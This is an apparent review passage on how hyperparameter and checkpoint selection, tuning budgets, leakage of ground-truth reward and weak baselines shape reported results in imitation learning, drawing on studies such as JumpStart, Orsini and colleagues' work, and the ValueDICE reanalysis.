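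RACE has its own settings, and choosing them can reintroduce leakage of the ground-truth reward. Its average regret over all sources of validation recordings was 0.090 with separate settings for each simulated task and 0.135 with shared settings. The real-robot results used task-specific settings, and they contain some leakage if the team chose those settings by comparing RACE's rankings with measured success. The result with shared settings is closer to what a user could achieve on a new task, and it was still better on average than those of the other proxies.

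*DataMIL* (2025) selects training data by estimating how each recorded sample affects the trained policy and keeping the best 10%. On four simulated tasks, success fell only slightly when these estimates came from a proxy instead of actual attempts by the policy.

#### Failures that recordings cannot contain

Cowling compared held-out action error with success in 930 attempts on a real robot arm. The 82 policies came from four types of model, including ACT and Diffusion Policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations of placing a ball in a basket. Cowling tested only the final checkpoint of each training run, so the study measures whether the error predicts success across policies, but not how much performance a team would lose by using it to choose checkpoints.

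Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds, lower error did not reliably go with higher success. Policies with lower error did tend to succeed more often within every type of model, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.88, but both error and success improve with more demonstrations. For ACT, the correlation was −0.88, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced about −0.89.

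A team already knows how many demonstrations it has, so it would want to use the proxy, action error, to compare policies trained on the same number. Four seeds of SmolVLA, a small pretrained model, were all trained on 200 demonstrations and started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts. Their action errors differed by about 1%. Choosing a seed by observed behaviour would make a large difference, but action error could not have identified the seed that moved in all ten attempts.

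Prediction error was also an unreliable way to compare methods. With 200 demonstrations, models with lower error tended to succeed less often, and the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90 across five model variants. The Diffusion Policy variant with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of its 110 attempts across all dataset sizes. This reversal is partly due to the measurement, because Cowling scored ACT on predictions 100 steps ahead and Diffusion Policy on 24, and errors grow with the number of steps. Cowling scored both SmolVLA and π0.5 on 50 steps, so their errors are comparable. Those errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%.

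Most of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA attempts and 96% of those by the Diffusion Policy variant. Evaluating on held-out demonstrations can't detect this problem because the person who recorded them always moved the arm. Many recordings also begin with a short pause, during which a policy that stays still scores well.

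Removing the pauses from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while its validation scores became slightly worse. Among the SmolVLA attempts in which the arm did move, lower action error was strongly associated with success (correlation −0.81).

Cowling also scored 700 intermediate checkpoints without running them on the robot. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error of the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended all of these runs at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training. Cowling therefore recommends using action error to decide when to stop.

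Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this advice. They tested intermediate checkpoints for success, and in simulation squared action error was a much worse guide to success than validation loss. The two studies don't directly conflict, because their policies, tasks and error formulas differ. But Cowling has no success rates for the intermediate checkpoints, and a falling action error doesn't establish that the later policies worked better.

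Cowling's study used only one task and one robot set-up, in dimmer lighting than in the recordings, and most policies had only ten attempts. The lighting mismatch may have caused some of the failures to start, so their frequency may not be typical. But any proxy that uses only recordings will miss behaviour that appears only when the policy is in control.

### Choosing on a separate month

A team can also select by the true performance measure but compute it on different episodes from those in the final test. Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) did this in *JAXNAVISIM*, using a simulator in which policies steer ships through recorded traffic near Singapore. They trained the policies on traffic from January to September and kept October to December for testing.

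For its main results, the paper chose each run's checkpoint by how often the ship reached its goal in the test months. It disclosed this and repeated the comparison under a stricter rule, choosing checkpoints on October and reporting results for November and December. When the choice affected an imitation policy that other methods depended on, those methods were retrained too.

The stricter rule made little difference. Across 28 combinations of method and region, selecting on the test months raised goal-reaching rates by an average of 0.19 percentage points, and the largest difference was 1.15 points. Excluding PPO, whose runs were very unstable, collision rates changed by at most 1.58 points. Two methods swapped ranks only where the gap between them was smaller than the variation between seeds.

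This result does not show that leakage is harmless, because October selection still uses goal reaching, a measure that an imitation user may not have. It therefore tests only whether the checkpoints were overfitted to particular test episodes. Such overfitting was likely to be small, since each region had between 2,454 and 7,600 test episodes and the team chose among only the last ten checkpoints of a run.

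Pham and colleagues also reported the final checkpoint of every run, which removes selection altogether. The following goal-reaching rates are for FM-BC, a form of BC that generates actions from random noise, and ReinFlow, which improves FM-BC's policy by reinforcement learning:

| Region | FM-BC, selected | FM-BC, final | ReinFlow, selected | ReinFlow, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 89.4% | 89.3% | 92.5% | 81.5% |
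| AESPA | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 80.0% |
| AEPBC | 89.8% | 89.6% | 92.6% | 70.8% |
| AWW | 77.7% | 77.5% | 82.2% | 82.0% |

ReinFlow wins in all four regions with selected checkpoints but loses in three of them with final checkpoints. Seven of its nine runs in those three regions got worse late in training. Selecting checkpoints on October avoided the bad ones just as well as selecting on the test months, so whether the team could measure goal reaching at all mattered far more than which month they used.

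ReinFlow trains on a reward, so its users can usually measure performance and choose a good checkpoint. FM-BC's last ten checkpoints are almost equally good, so its users don't need to measure performance to choose among them. If an adversarial imitation method declined as ReinFlow did, its users would need a proxy to detect it.

### Why the effect varies so much

The size of the effect depends partly on how different the candidates are. Pham and colleagues chose among neighbouring FM-BC checkpoints, and even the final one was within 0.3 points of the best. Hussenot and colleagues chose among random configurations, whose policies for adversarial imitation on Humanoid could range from barely better than random actions to as good as the demonstrator.

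The replacement signal matters just as much. October's goal-reaching rate predicts the rate in November and December almost perfectly. State divergence is less direct but still measures what happens when the policy acts, whereas action error measures only what the policy would do in states the demonstrator reached. A policy that never starts moving can score well on action error but should score badly on state divergence, because it visits almost none of the later states in the demonstrations.

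On a physical robot, however, calculating state divergence requires running each candidate policy. Someone watching those runs could often judge success directly, so state divergence, the best proxy in the simulated tasks, saves little effort. It is more useful when people can run a policy safely but can't easily say how good its behaviour is.

Nearly any reasonable selection rule would have found a good adversarial policy on HalfCheetah, but the same method's performance on Humanoid depended heavily on its settings. A benchmark made up mostly of easy tasks like HalfCheetah could therefore make tuning on return look harmless.

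Most of these experiments change how checkpoints are chosen, and only Hussenot and colleagues changed the rule for choosing configurations on a large scale. The evidence that this rule can change the ranking of imitation methods therefore comes mainly from one set of policies from 2021, which includes neither diffusion policies nor the large pretrained models now common in robot imitation. For those models, the newer studies show that choosing checkpoints by a poor proxy can greatly reduce performance, but they do not establish how much of a published lead comes from choosing configurations by success.

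## Comparisons that give every method the same tuning budget

The usual remedy for unequal tuning is to give every method the same number of trials. Three research teams have done this for imitation methods on a large scale, and all three judged configurations by environment return. Their comparisons remove most of the inequality, but ground-truth reward still leaks into the tuning.

### Two equal budgets with opposite winners

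Arulkumaran and Lillrank ran their comparison twice. In the 2021 version of *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, they implemented seven methods in one codebase and gave each 20 trials of Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new configuration using the results of earlier trials. They then trained the best configurations with five seeds on four robots in the PyBullet simulator. The best method overall was GMMIL, which resembles GAIL but replaces the trained classifier with a fixed formula that measures how similar the policy's state-action pairs are to the demonstrator's. On HalfCheetah, GAIL's return was −863 and BC's was 509.

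In 2023, Arulkumaran and Lillrank published a rewritten version with 30 trials per method, ten seeds, a different simulator (MuJoCo) and public recordings. They also replaced PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm inside the imitation methods, with SAC. This time GAIL was the best method overall and GMMIL nearly failed. These are some of the returns with 5 and 25 demonstrations:

| Method | HalfCheetah, 5 | HalfCheetah, 25 | Ant, 5 | Ant, 25 |
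|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 11,239 | 11,392 | 5,439 | 5,558 |
| PWIL | 10,776 | 10,786 | 3,168 | 5,040 |
| AdRIL | 37 | 11,244 | 1,192 | 5,246 |
| BC | 52 | 5,551 | 588 | 4,698 |
| GMMIL | 300 | 620 | 575 | −8 |

(AdRIL rewards the demonstrator's state-action pairs and penalises those from earlier versions of the policy.)

Returns from the two simulators are on different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. Both versions gave every method the same number of trials, so equal budgets don't guarantee a stable ranking. Too much changed between the versions to isolate one cause, but the reinforcement learning algorithm is the most likely. The PPO agent in the first version was weak, so a method could learn a good reward and still score badly because PPO failed to maximise it. Scores also varied widely, so part of the 2021 order may have been due to luck.

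Using one reinforcement learning algorithm for every method makes a comparison simpler, but it favours the methods that suit that algorithm. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from episodes the current policy has just produced, while SAC is off-policy and also reuses old ones. GMMIL and two other methods, RED and DRIL, originally used on-policy algorithms. Arulkumaran and Lillrank had tuned those versions successfully in their early code, but could not get the off-policy versions to work even after considerable extra tuning. They suspect a fundamental problem with the conversion. GMMIL's low scores are therefore evidence about GMMIL combined with SAC, and only weak evidence about the method as originally published.

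#### The search still used the true reward

For each number of demonstrations, the 2023 search tuned one configuration per method for all four robots, maximising the lowest of the four cumulative rewards. These must be the simulator's rewards, because BC has no learned reward and its search used the same objective. Arulkumaran and Lillrank list the use of proxy rewards for evaluation as an open question.

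The learned reward rose even in their failed runs of GMMIL, RED and DRIL, so it would not have been a useful substitute for the true return in tuning these methods. A user would expect it to rise as a policy gets better at imitating, and could easily have thought that the methods were working. Hussenot and colleagues had also found a method's own learned reward to be a poor guide.

Choosing one configuration for four robots also affects the ranking. With 5 demonstrations, AdRIL had the highest return on Hopper (3,584) but learned almost nothing on HalfCheetah. Its performance depends heavily on one setting, which controls how often it begins a new round of penalties. The search switched the penalties off with 5 demonstrations and selected longer rounds with 25 than with 10. A user with one robot would tune for that robot and might get much better results from AdRIL than the table suggests.

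#### What the 30 trials leave out

GAIL's entry in the 2023 comparison covers a family of methods. Its search space included the reward formulas of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL, three loss functions for the classifier, and several ways to regularize the classifier. Other papers treat some of these variants as separate methods. Having more options makes it more likely that one of them works well, but it also makes the search harder. The methods had between 7 and 18 settings each, and trying two alternative values for each of 18 settings, one at a time, would take 36 trials.

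GAIL probably did well with 30 trials because Arulkumaran and Lillrank already knew which settings to search. They took their search ranges from the original papers and from the options that Orsini and colleagues had tested on adversarial methods, in experiments that included the same four robots. They name this earlier work as one reason why GAIL's win was unsurprising. GAIL's 30 trials don't include that earlier tuning, and AdRIL and GMMIL had no comparable tuning to draw on.

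### Adversarial design choices under equal search

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents. They built one configurable adversarial method and sampled all of its design choices together at random, rather than comparing named methods as published. They used ten tasks, five with Gym robots and five from Adroit. The Adroit tasks were pen, door and hammer with demonstrations from a trained agent, and door and hammer again with demonstrations from a person.

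The study scored each design option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations that contained it, so every option got the same tuning budget of about 13 trials. A configuration's score was its environment return averaged over ten evaluations during training, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy.

#### Improvements that shrank

A classifier that becomes too accurate gives the policy little to learn from, so researchers restrain it with regularisers. One of these, the gradient penalty, discourages the classifier's output from changing too sharply. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis concluded that the gradient penalty was necessary for good performance with off-policy algorithms. According to Orsini and colleagues, however, Blondé's team tested the regularisers with a single configuration.

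In the larger experiment, the gradient penalty did about as well as dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and weight decay (pulling the network's weights towards zero). Both are standard in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen either used in adversarial imitation. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, was slightly better than all three. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, well-tuned agents performed excellently without a regulariser. Regularisation did help on Humanoid and the Adroit tasks, so the special techniques are useful there, but most of their advantage over ordinary ones disappeared.

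An interaction between the classifier's learning rate and its regulariser may explain the earlier conclusion. Without a regulariser, the classifier worked best with a learning rate of 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. With a gradient penalty, the classifier's learning rate mattered much less. A researcher who fixed this rate at an ordinary value and compared runs with and without the penalty would conclude that the penalty was essential. The comparison would be unfair despite the identical settings, because the learning rate would suit only the run with the penalty.

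Starting from a BC policy and mixing demonstrations into the reinforcement learning data each gave a very small gain in most environments. One of AIRL's changes to the classifier had hardly any effect, and another lowered performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. But Fu and colleagues introduced those changes to recover rewards that transfer to new situations, which this experiment did not test.

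Rescaling each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 could greatly raise or lower performance, depending on the task, and the effect was often much larger than that of changing the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm. A team that introduced a new reward formula and chose the best input scaling only for its own method could easily credit the formula with a gain that came from the scaling.

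#### Ranges and sensitivity

A random search favours regularisers that work under most of their own settings. To check for this, Orsini and colleagues repeated the analysis with each regulariser's own settings at their best values, and the ranking did not change. They also set every other setting to its best overall value, chose the classifier's learning rate and input scaling separately for each regulariser and task, and trained the resulting configurations with 30 seeds. Their conclusion therefore does not depend only on how they sampled.

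Orsini and colleagues' result for FAIRL is less certain. Its reward formula did so much worse than the others in their first experiment that they dropped it from the main one. Yet Ghasemipour and colleagues had found that FAIRL matched or slightly beat AIRL. Orsini and colleagues blame FAIRL's poor results mostly on the off-policy algorithms, and suspect that an exponential term in the formula produces extreme rewards. FAIRL is also sensitive to its settings. Ghasemipour and colleagues searched a range chosen to suit it, while Orsini and colleagues drew from broad ranges shared by all the formulas. Both results can be right, but someone using FAIRL for the first time on a new task is probably closer to Orsini and colleagues' situation.

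#### Human demonstrations change the best choice

AIRL's reward formula performed best with recordings from trained agents, but GAIL's original formula did better with human recordings of the door and hammer tasks. Giving the classifier actions as well as states helped on most tasks with agent recordings, but with human recordings it was better to use states alone. Smaller classifiers, lower learning rates and stronger regularisation also worked better with human recordings.

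Orsini and colleagues suggest that exact imitation may be impossible on these tasks because the human demonstrator could stop when the task was done, but the policy always has to act for 200 steps. In theory, AIRL's formula sets no limit on the penalty for visiting a state that the demonstrator never visits, whereas GAIL's formula does. A bounded penalty may work better when some mismatch is unavoidable.

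Only two tasks had human recordings, and some of the hammer recordings probably show failed attempts, so there is too little evidence to prefer GAIL's formula for human data in general. But the result is a problem for anyone who tunes on synthetic demonstrations and hopes the settings will work on human ones. People use human demonstrations mainly when no reward is available, and without a reward they can't retune by return.

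### JumpStart

Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours, or about six hours per policy. All ten methods are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of recordings and never act in the simulator during training. Half of the datasets come from continuous-control tasks, such as robots and mazes, and half come from Atari games, on which only five of the methods ran.

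The methods differ in whether they use the rewards stored in the recordings:

| Method | Use of recorded rewards | Settings searched | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | None | 6 | 50 passes through the data |
| ACT | None | 6 | 100 passes |
| VQ-BeT | None | 12 | 300 passes |
| Diffusion Policy | None | 7 | 100 passes |
| BCP | Selects the better episodes, then runs BC | 7 | 50 passes |
| Decision Transformer | Predicts actions for a requested return | 10 | 50 passes |
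| BCQ | Estimates the value of actions | 11 | 500,000 updates |
| CQL | Estimates the value of actions | 10 | 500,000 updates |
| IQL | Estimates the value of actions | 7 | 500,000 updates |
| ReBRAC | Estimates the value of actions | 9 | 500,000 updates |

(The settings and training lengths are those for continuous control.)

#### What guided the search

Omi and colleagues used random search and an algorithm that directs later trials towards configurations similar to earlier good ones. They don't state which score they gave this algorithm, but it was almost certainly the policy's return in the simulator, averaged over 100 episodes, because they describe no other measure of a policy's performance.

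This is leakage for BC, ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, which otherwise never see a reward. The other six methods may use the recorded rewards, but new returns from the simulator are extra information for them too, since offline learning is meant to avoid trying policies out. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) points out that the field has no agreed rule on this. Some teams tune extensively in the target environment while others use only results on related datasets, which confounds comparisons between their papers. JumpStart avoids this confound by applying one rule to every method.

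#### Which rankings changed

To see what tuning changed, Omi and colleagues ran five of the methods using their original code, with either the recommended settings or those published for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets used in both the tuned and untuned runs, BCQ did better than IQL before tuning and worse afterwards, as measured by both the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from the demonstrator's score).

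Tuning may not be the whole explanation, because the tuned models used a common library while the reference runs used the inventors' code. Henderson and colleagues found that differences between code libraries alone could change TRPO's return ninefold. The result still shows that a comparison that uses published code and settings can lead to the opposite conclusion from a tuned one.

BC also did better here than it usually does in a well-known set of offline benchmarks by Tarasov and colleagues. It ranked around the middle on continuous control, whereas it often comes near the bottom in those benchmarks. Because the datasets and code differ, this is weaker evidence about tuning than a direct before-and-after test.

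On Atari, BCP had the highest interquartile mean (0.99), followed by BC (0.95), CQL (0.91), Decision Transformer (0.84) and BCQ (0.05). The Atari recordings all came from well-trained policies, which are good examples to imitate. On continuous control, ACT ranked first overall. A method that ignores rewards therefore ranked first in one half of the benchmark and second in the other, though the true return was used to help choose its settings in both.

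Another experiment gives cleaner evidence of how much tuning matters. Omi and colleagues compared three ways of setting six of the methods on 25 held-out datasets, with the same library throughout:

| Settings | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Defaults derived from other datasets | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned on the dataset itself | 0.93 | 0.27 |

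The new defaults are the median values of each numerical setting among the best 10% of trials on each of the other datasets. They recovered half of the gain from full tuning without any trials on the target task. This approach is promising for imitation learning users, who may have a reward for other tasks but not for their own.

The one-half figure may be optimistic for a truly new task. The benchmark has several datasets for most robots, and Omi and colleagues don't say that they removed a robot's other datasets when they held one out. BC was also the only one of the six methods that ignored rewards, so the average is weak evidence of how well settings for ACT or Diffusion Policy would transfer.

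#### How many trials are enough

On continuous control, the ranking kept changing after the best scores had levelled off, probably because the top methods scored almost the same. On the simulated MuJoCo robots, seven of the methods had interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, so a tiny improvement in one could move it up several places.

On Atari, by contrast, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving throughout the search. The Atari comparison had only five methods, and BCQ was so far behind that more tuning was unlikely to change its position.

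Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, but warn that continuous-control rankings can still change with more trials. Many careful imitation comparisons are small by this standard. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried 16 configurations per method, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank used 20 and then 30. These budgets may be enough to get a good score from each method but not to determine which method is best.

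Omi and colleagues found that results varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of cases. This supports devoting more compute to search, but the percentage is probably too high. They trained each configuration in the search once, so the variation between configurations includes seed noise. That variation also depends on the search range, since a wider range includes more configurations that fail completely. Their practical point still holds. If a team copies a baseline's settings from an older paper and trains it with ten seeds, it gets a precise estimate of what may be a bad configuration.

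#### Rankings also depend on the datasets

Even giving each method about 200 tuning trials does not settle which one is best in general. When Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 10 continuous-control datasets, a method other than the overall winner came first on both measures in about 25% of the groups. With groups of 20, this fell to about 15%. Decision Transformer had an advantage on the Adroit datasets, and BCQ had one on the point-mass mazes.

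Method rankings also transferred poorly between recordings made by people, scripts, trained agents and cloned policies. The average rank correlation between these sources was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. Most sources had only four to eight datasets, so the individual correlations are rough, but the pattern agrees with Orsini and colleagues' findings for human and synthetic demonstrations. An equal-budget comparison on four robots with recordings from one kind of demonstrator may be fair and still not predict how the methods rank in other settings.

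### What equal trials leave unequal

Giving every method the same number of trials can favor methods with fewer sensitive settings. Suppose a method works only if each of its sensitive settings is in a good range, and that range covers 30% of the values searched for the setting. With two sensitive settings, 9% of random configurations work, and 13 trials have a 71% chance of including at least one of them. With four sensitive settings, that chance falls to 10%.

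The number of settings a method has is a poor guide to how hard it is to tune. Omi and colleagues found that most methods are sensitive mainly to one to three settings, so VQ-BeT's twelve are less of a disadvantage than they seem. But the settings that matter often change from one dataset to another, so a team can't safely leave the rest out of the search. The most important setting isn't always the learning rate; for BCQ on continuous control, it was the discount factor.

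Prior knowledge can make tuning much easier. If the inventors of the method with four sensitive settings know enough to cut each range to 60% of its width without losing any good values, half of each remaining range is good, and the chance of success in 13 trials rises from 10% to 57%. The paper would still report 13 trials. Prior knowledge usually favours a new method, but an old and popular one can benefit too, as GAIL probably did in 2023.

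Omi and colleagues tested whether their tuning ranges were too narrow by checking how often good configurations lay near the edge. If the best values were outside a range, the top 10% of trials should cluster near its limits. For the typical method, the share of trials near an edge was almost the same among the top trials as among all trials, with a median difference of 0.1 percentage points. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for CQL, which came last on continuous control. Narrow ranges are unlikely to explain CQL's result, since its inventors' own code performed about as well as the tuned version.

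This test can't find good values that were not on the list. For example, ACT could predict its actions only in blocks of 2 or 8 steps, while Cowling scored ACT on predictions 100 steps ahead. The test's published results also leave out Diffusion Policy, one of the two weakest methods on continuous control.

#### Trials, compute and simulator steps

Trials also differ in cost. BC needs no simulator during training, on-policy methods use many simulator steps, and off-policy methods use fewer steps but may do more computation for each one. Consider three methods that are equally good and equally sensitive, with μ = 0.70 and σ = 0.10 in the normal model and no seed noise. The costs are invented, and the steps include 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps per trial:

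| Method | Cost of one trial | 5 trials each | 20 GPU-hours each | 5 million steps each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.2 GPU-hours, 50,000 steps | 0.816 | 0.951 (100 trials) | 0.951 (100 trials) |
| Off-policy adversarial | 4 GPU-hours, 1 million steps | 0.816 | 0.816 (5 trials) | 0.816 (5 trials) |
| On-policy adversarial | 1 GPU-hour, 5 million steps | 0.816 | 0.887 (20 trials) | 0.700 (1 trial) |

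All three budgets are equal in some sense, but whether the on-policy method ties with, beats or loses to the off-policy method depends on what the team holds constant. Even if the off-policy method were better by 0.05 on average, it would lose under equal compute, scoring 0.866 to the on-policy method's 0.887.

The fairest budget depends on what is scarce for the user. Someone with a fast simulator and a few GPUs should care about compute. On a physical robot, steps matter more because each one takes time and wears out the hardware. Equal trials make most sense when evaluating a finished policy takes the most effort, for instance because a person has to watch it. JumpStart gave every method the same number of trials but not the same compute, since Omi and colleagues trained each type of method for about as long as its reward took to level off on a few test datasets. This is a reasonable way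 to find out what each method can do, but it hides how little compute BC needs.

In imitation learning, the choice of budget also determines how much the true reward leaks into each method's tuning. Under equal compute, the team in the example scores BC's policies on 5,000 test episodes and the off-policy method's on 250, so BC's search uses the true reward from 20 times as many episodes.

BC's extra trials may help very little when users can't select by the return. Suppose the BC user has only recordings and selects by prediction error, which has a correlation of 0.3 with the true score. The off-policy user can run policies in the simulator and selects by state divergence, which has a correlation of 0.8. BC's expected score is then 0.775 after 100 trials, while the off-policy method's is 0.793 after 5 trials.

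## Reported gains traced to weak baselines and episode endings

Large comparisons can show that a method's lead shrinks under equal tuning, but they change too many things at once to show what caused the lead. Finding the cause requires taking one published result and varying the likely causes one at a time. The most thorough case in imitation learning concerns ValueDICE, an adversarial method. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) reported that ValueDICE beat BC when both learned from a single demonstration and neither could act in the simulator.

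This was surprising, because without the simulator ValueDICE has the same information as BC. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cited an earlier theorem implying that no method that learns only from recordings can do much better than BC in the worst case. A method can still do better on particular tasks, so the theorem didn't refute the result, but it was a good reason to check the result.

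### What ValueDICE optimises

Adversarial methods try to make the policy visit the same state-action pairs as the demonstrator, in the same proportions. Measuring the mismatch normally takes fresh episodes from the current policy. ValueDICE avoids this by rewriting the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The policy π trains against a second function, ν, which assigns a number to every state-action pair. The policy tries to maximise the following quantity, and ν tries to minimise it:

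log E_rec[exp(ν(s, a) − γ·ν(s′, a′))] − (1 − γ)·E_start[ν(s₀, a₀)]

The first average is over recorded pairs (s, a), where s′ is the next state in the recording. The second is over starting states s₀. The policy supplies the actions a′ and a₀, and γ is the discount factor. Neither average requires an episode from the policy, so ValueDICE can train on recordings alone. When the simulator is available, Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson mix in the policy's experience with a weight of 10%.

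Li and colleagues asked what this objective demands when γ is 0. ValueDICE treats every recorded state as a possible starting state, so with T recorded pairs the quantity becomes

log[(1/T)·Σ exp ν(s_t, a_t)] − (1/T)·Σ E_π[ν(s_t, a)]

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, but the policy sometimes takes a different one. ν can then grow without limit on that unrecorded action. The first term stays the same because it contains only recorded state-action pairs, while the second drives the total to minus infinity. To avoid this, the policy must always copy the recorded action, which is also what BC learns to do.

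The proof covers only the tabular case with γ = 0. In the tabular case, there are finitely many states and actions, and learning about one state changes nothing about the others, whereas a neural network generalises between states. ValueDICE also normally uses γ = 0.99. Even where the proof applies, BC's policy is only one of many optimal policies, because the objective ignores states that the demonstrator never visited.

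Li and colleagues proved a stronger result about a related method that measures the mismatch by absolute differences. When there is only one demonstration and the policy acts at random in unrecorded states, BC's policy is the method's only optimum. They expect something similar to hold for ValueDICE with a positive discount factor but could not prove it.

Their experiments partly fill this gap. ValueDICE still beat plain behavioral cloning on simulated robots when they set the discount factor γ to 0, so its lead did not depend on accounting for future steps.

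### Regularisation, implementation and the benchmark

If the two methods optimise for nearly the same policy, something other than the objective must explain why ValueDICE found a better one. One possible explanation is regularisation. ValueDICE's policy network has an orthogonal regulariser, which penalises similarity between weight vectors within a layer. Li and colleagues found that ValueDICE performed poorly without it. Plain BC did well early in training and then got worse, as expected of a network overfitting a single recording. With a small amount of weight decay, BC nearly matched the demonstrator and performed about as well as ValueDICE. They ran five seeds and published the returns only as learning curves, so the remaining gap is hard to state exactly.

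Unequal regularisation therefore explains ValueDICE's lead in Li and colleagues' reproduction. It explains the original result less well, because Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson write that they gave BC the same regularisation as ValueDICE's policy. Still, that regularisation may have suited ValueDICE better.

The original gap more likely came from how BC was implemented. In the original code, BC used the same hidden layers to learn an average action and the spread around it. Li and colleagues found that this version performed very badly because learning the spread interfered with learning the average. Their own BC outputs a single action and minimises squared error. They acknowledge that the original design was meant to be fair, since ValueDICE's policy also has a spread. Running both versions of BC with and without each penalty would show how much each change contributes.

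The benchmark also makes imitation easier, because the simulated robots behave almost deterministically and every episode starts from nearly the same state. A policy that has learned one complete recording can roughly replay it and rarely meets an unfamiliar state, so its errors have little chance to compound. In theory, BC's worst-case shortfall grows with the square of the episode length in general, but only linearly when the task is deterministic. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the general bound is 1,000 times larger. Because a policy can pass this test by replaying a recording, the results provide little evidence of how ValueDICE would handle unfamiliar states.

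Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose the strength of the weight decay. If they chose it by comparing returns, the repaired baseline also benefited from leakage. A user with one demonstration would have little held-out data to choose it with, but a small penalty was enough, which suggests that the choice doesn't need to be precise.

*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) identified several technical faults in ValueDICE, including biased gradient estimates, and reported that a corrected version recovers the demonstrator's performance from one recording without the simulator. BC with weight decay nearly recovers that performance under the same conditions, so success on this test is weak evidence that a method improves on BC.

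*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) had already grouped ValueDICE with BC on theoretical grounds. Neither method needs to observe the consequences of its own actions, and both have a worst-case shortfall that grows with the square of the episode length. On most of the paper's simulated robot tasks, BC, ValueDICE and a new method of the same type performed alike. But using the simulator did help on HalfCheetah, where AdRIL learned a strong policy from far less data than BC needed.

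### Keeping every twentieth pair

Many imitation benchmarks keep only every twentieth state-action pair from each demonstration, which reduces a 1,000-step episode to 50 pairs. Ho and Ermon did this for GAIL, and many later teams copied them. Kostrikov and colleagues, who followed the same protocol for Discriminator-Actor-Critic, say that the purpose is to make the task harder and that BC is competitive with GAIL on full demonstrations.

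There are reasonable arguments for thinning. A benchmark can't rank methods that all match the demonstrator. Neighbouring states are nearly identical, so 50 pairs spread over an episode carry much more information than 50 consecutive ones. Thinned recordings also test whether a method can use the simulator to work out what happens between the recorded states.

The objection is that thinning makes the task harder mainly for BC. An adversarial method can visit the missing states in the simulator, but BC has to extrapolate from the states that remain. A robot that records demonstrations normally saves every step, so few users would face this problem. Hussenot and colleagues left thinning out for that reason. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object to "contriving ways to handicap BC" and prefer tasks that are hard in the way real robot problems are.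 Li and colleagues suggest random disturbances and more varied starting states, which would make replaying a recording less useful without deleting any data.

Spencer and colleagues trained BC on 25 demonstrations per task with seven seeds, and they don't describe thinning the demonstrations. They trained networks with two layers of 512 units for 20 million steps.

| Robot | Demonstrator's return | BC's return |
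|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
| Walker | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

They also repeated experiments in which other teams had reported weak results for BC, and got reasonable performance with better optimisation and different networks. However, 25 full recordings contain up to 25,000 pairs, while four thinned ones contain about 200. The table shows that BC can solve these tasks with plenty of data, but it doesn't contradict GAIL's lead over BC on thinned recordings. That lead is real, but it is evidence about learning from sparse data with a simulator, so it does not show that BC fails with four ordinary demonstrations.

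ValueDICE's original tests used complete recordings, which turned out to favour it. When Li and colleagues gave it ten thinned recordings and access to the simulator, it failed, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked. They attribute the failure to ValueDICE's lack of a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network that stabilises training. They did not test this by adding one to ValueDICE, which also differs from Discriminator-Actor-Critic in other ways.

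Ten thinned recordings also hold only about half as many pairs as one complete recording. But Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned from the same pairs, so they contained enough information for a method that uses the simulator well.

The source of the demonstrations can matter as much as their spacing. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) reports that ValueDICE's performance on HalfCheetah varied with the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the demonstrator, and that ValueDICE sometimes failed to learn the demonstrator's policy at all.

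### Behavioural cloning with modern networks

The same kind of mismatch affects more recent claims about robot manipulation. Researchers have often reported that policies that generate actions from random noise, such as Diffusion Policy, beat regression, the older form of BC that predicts one action and minimises squared error. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) suspected that these comparisons had given the new policies better networks as well as a new training method.

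One study trained the networks from flow policies, close relatives of Diffusion Policy, by regression with the noise input set to zero. Across 28 benchmarks, including tasks with camera images and written instructions, the flow policies beat the regression versions by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. The choice of network usually mattered much more than whether it was trained with flow or regression.

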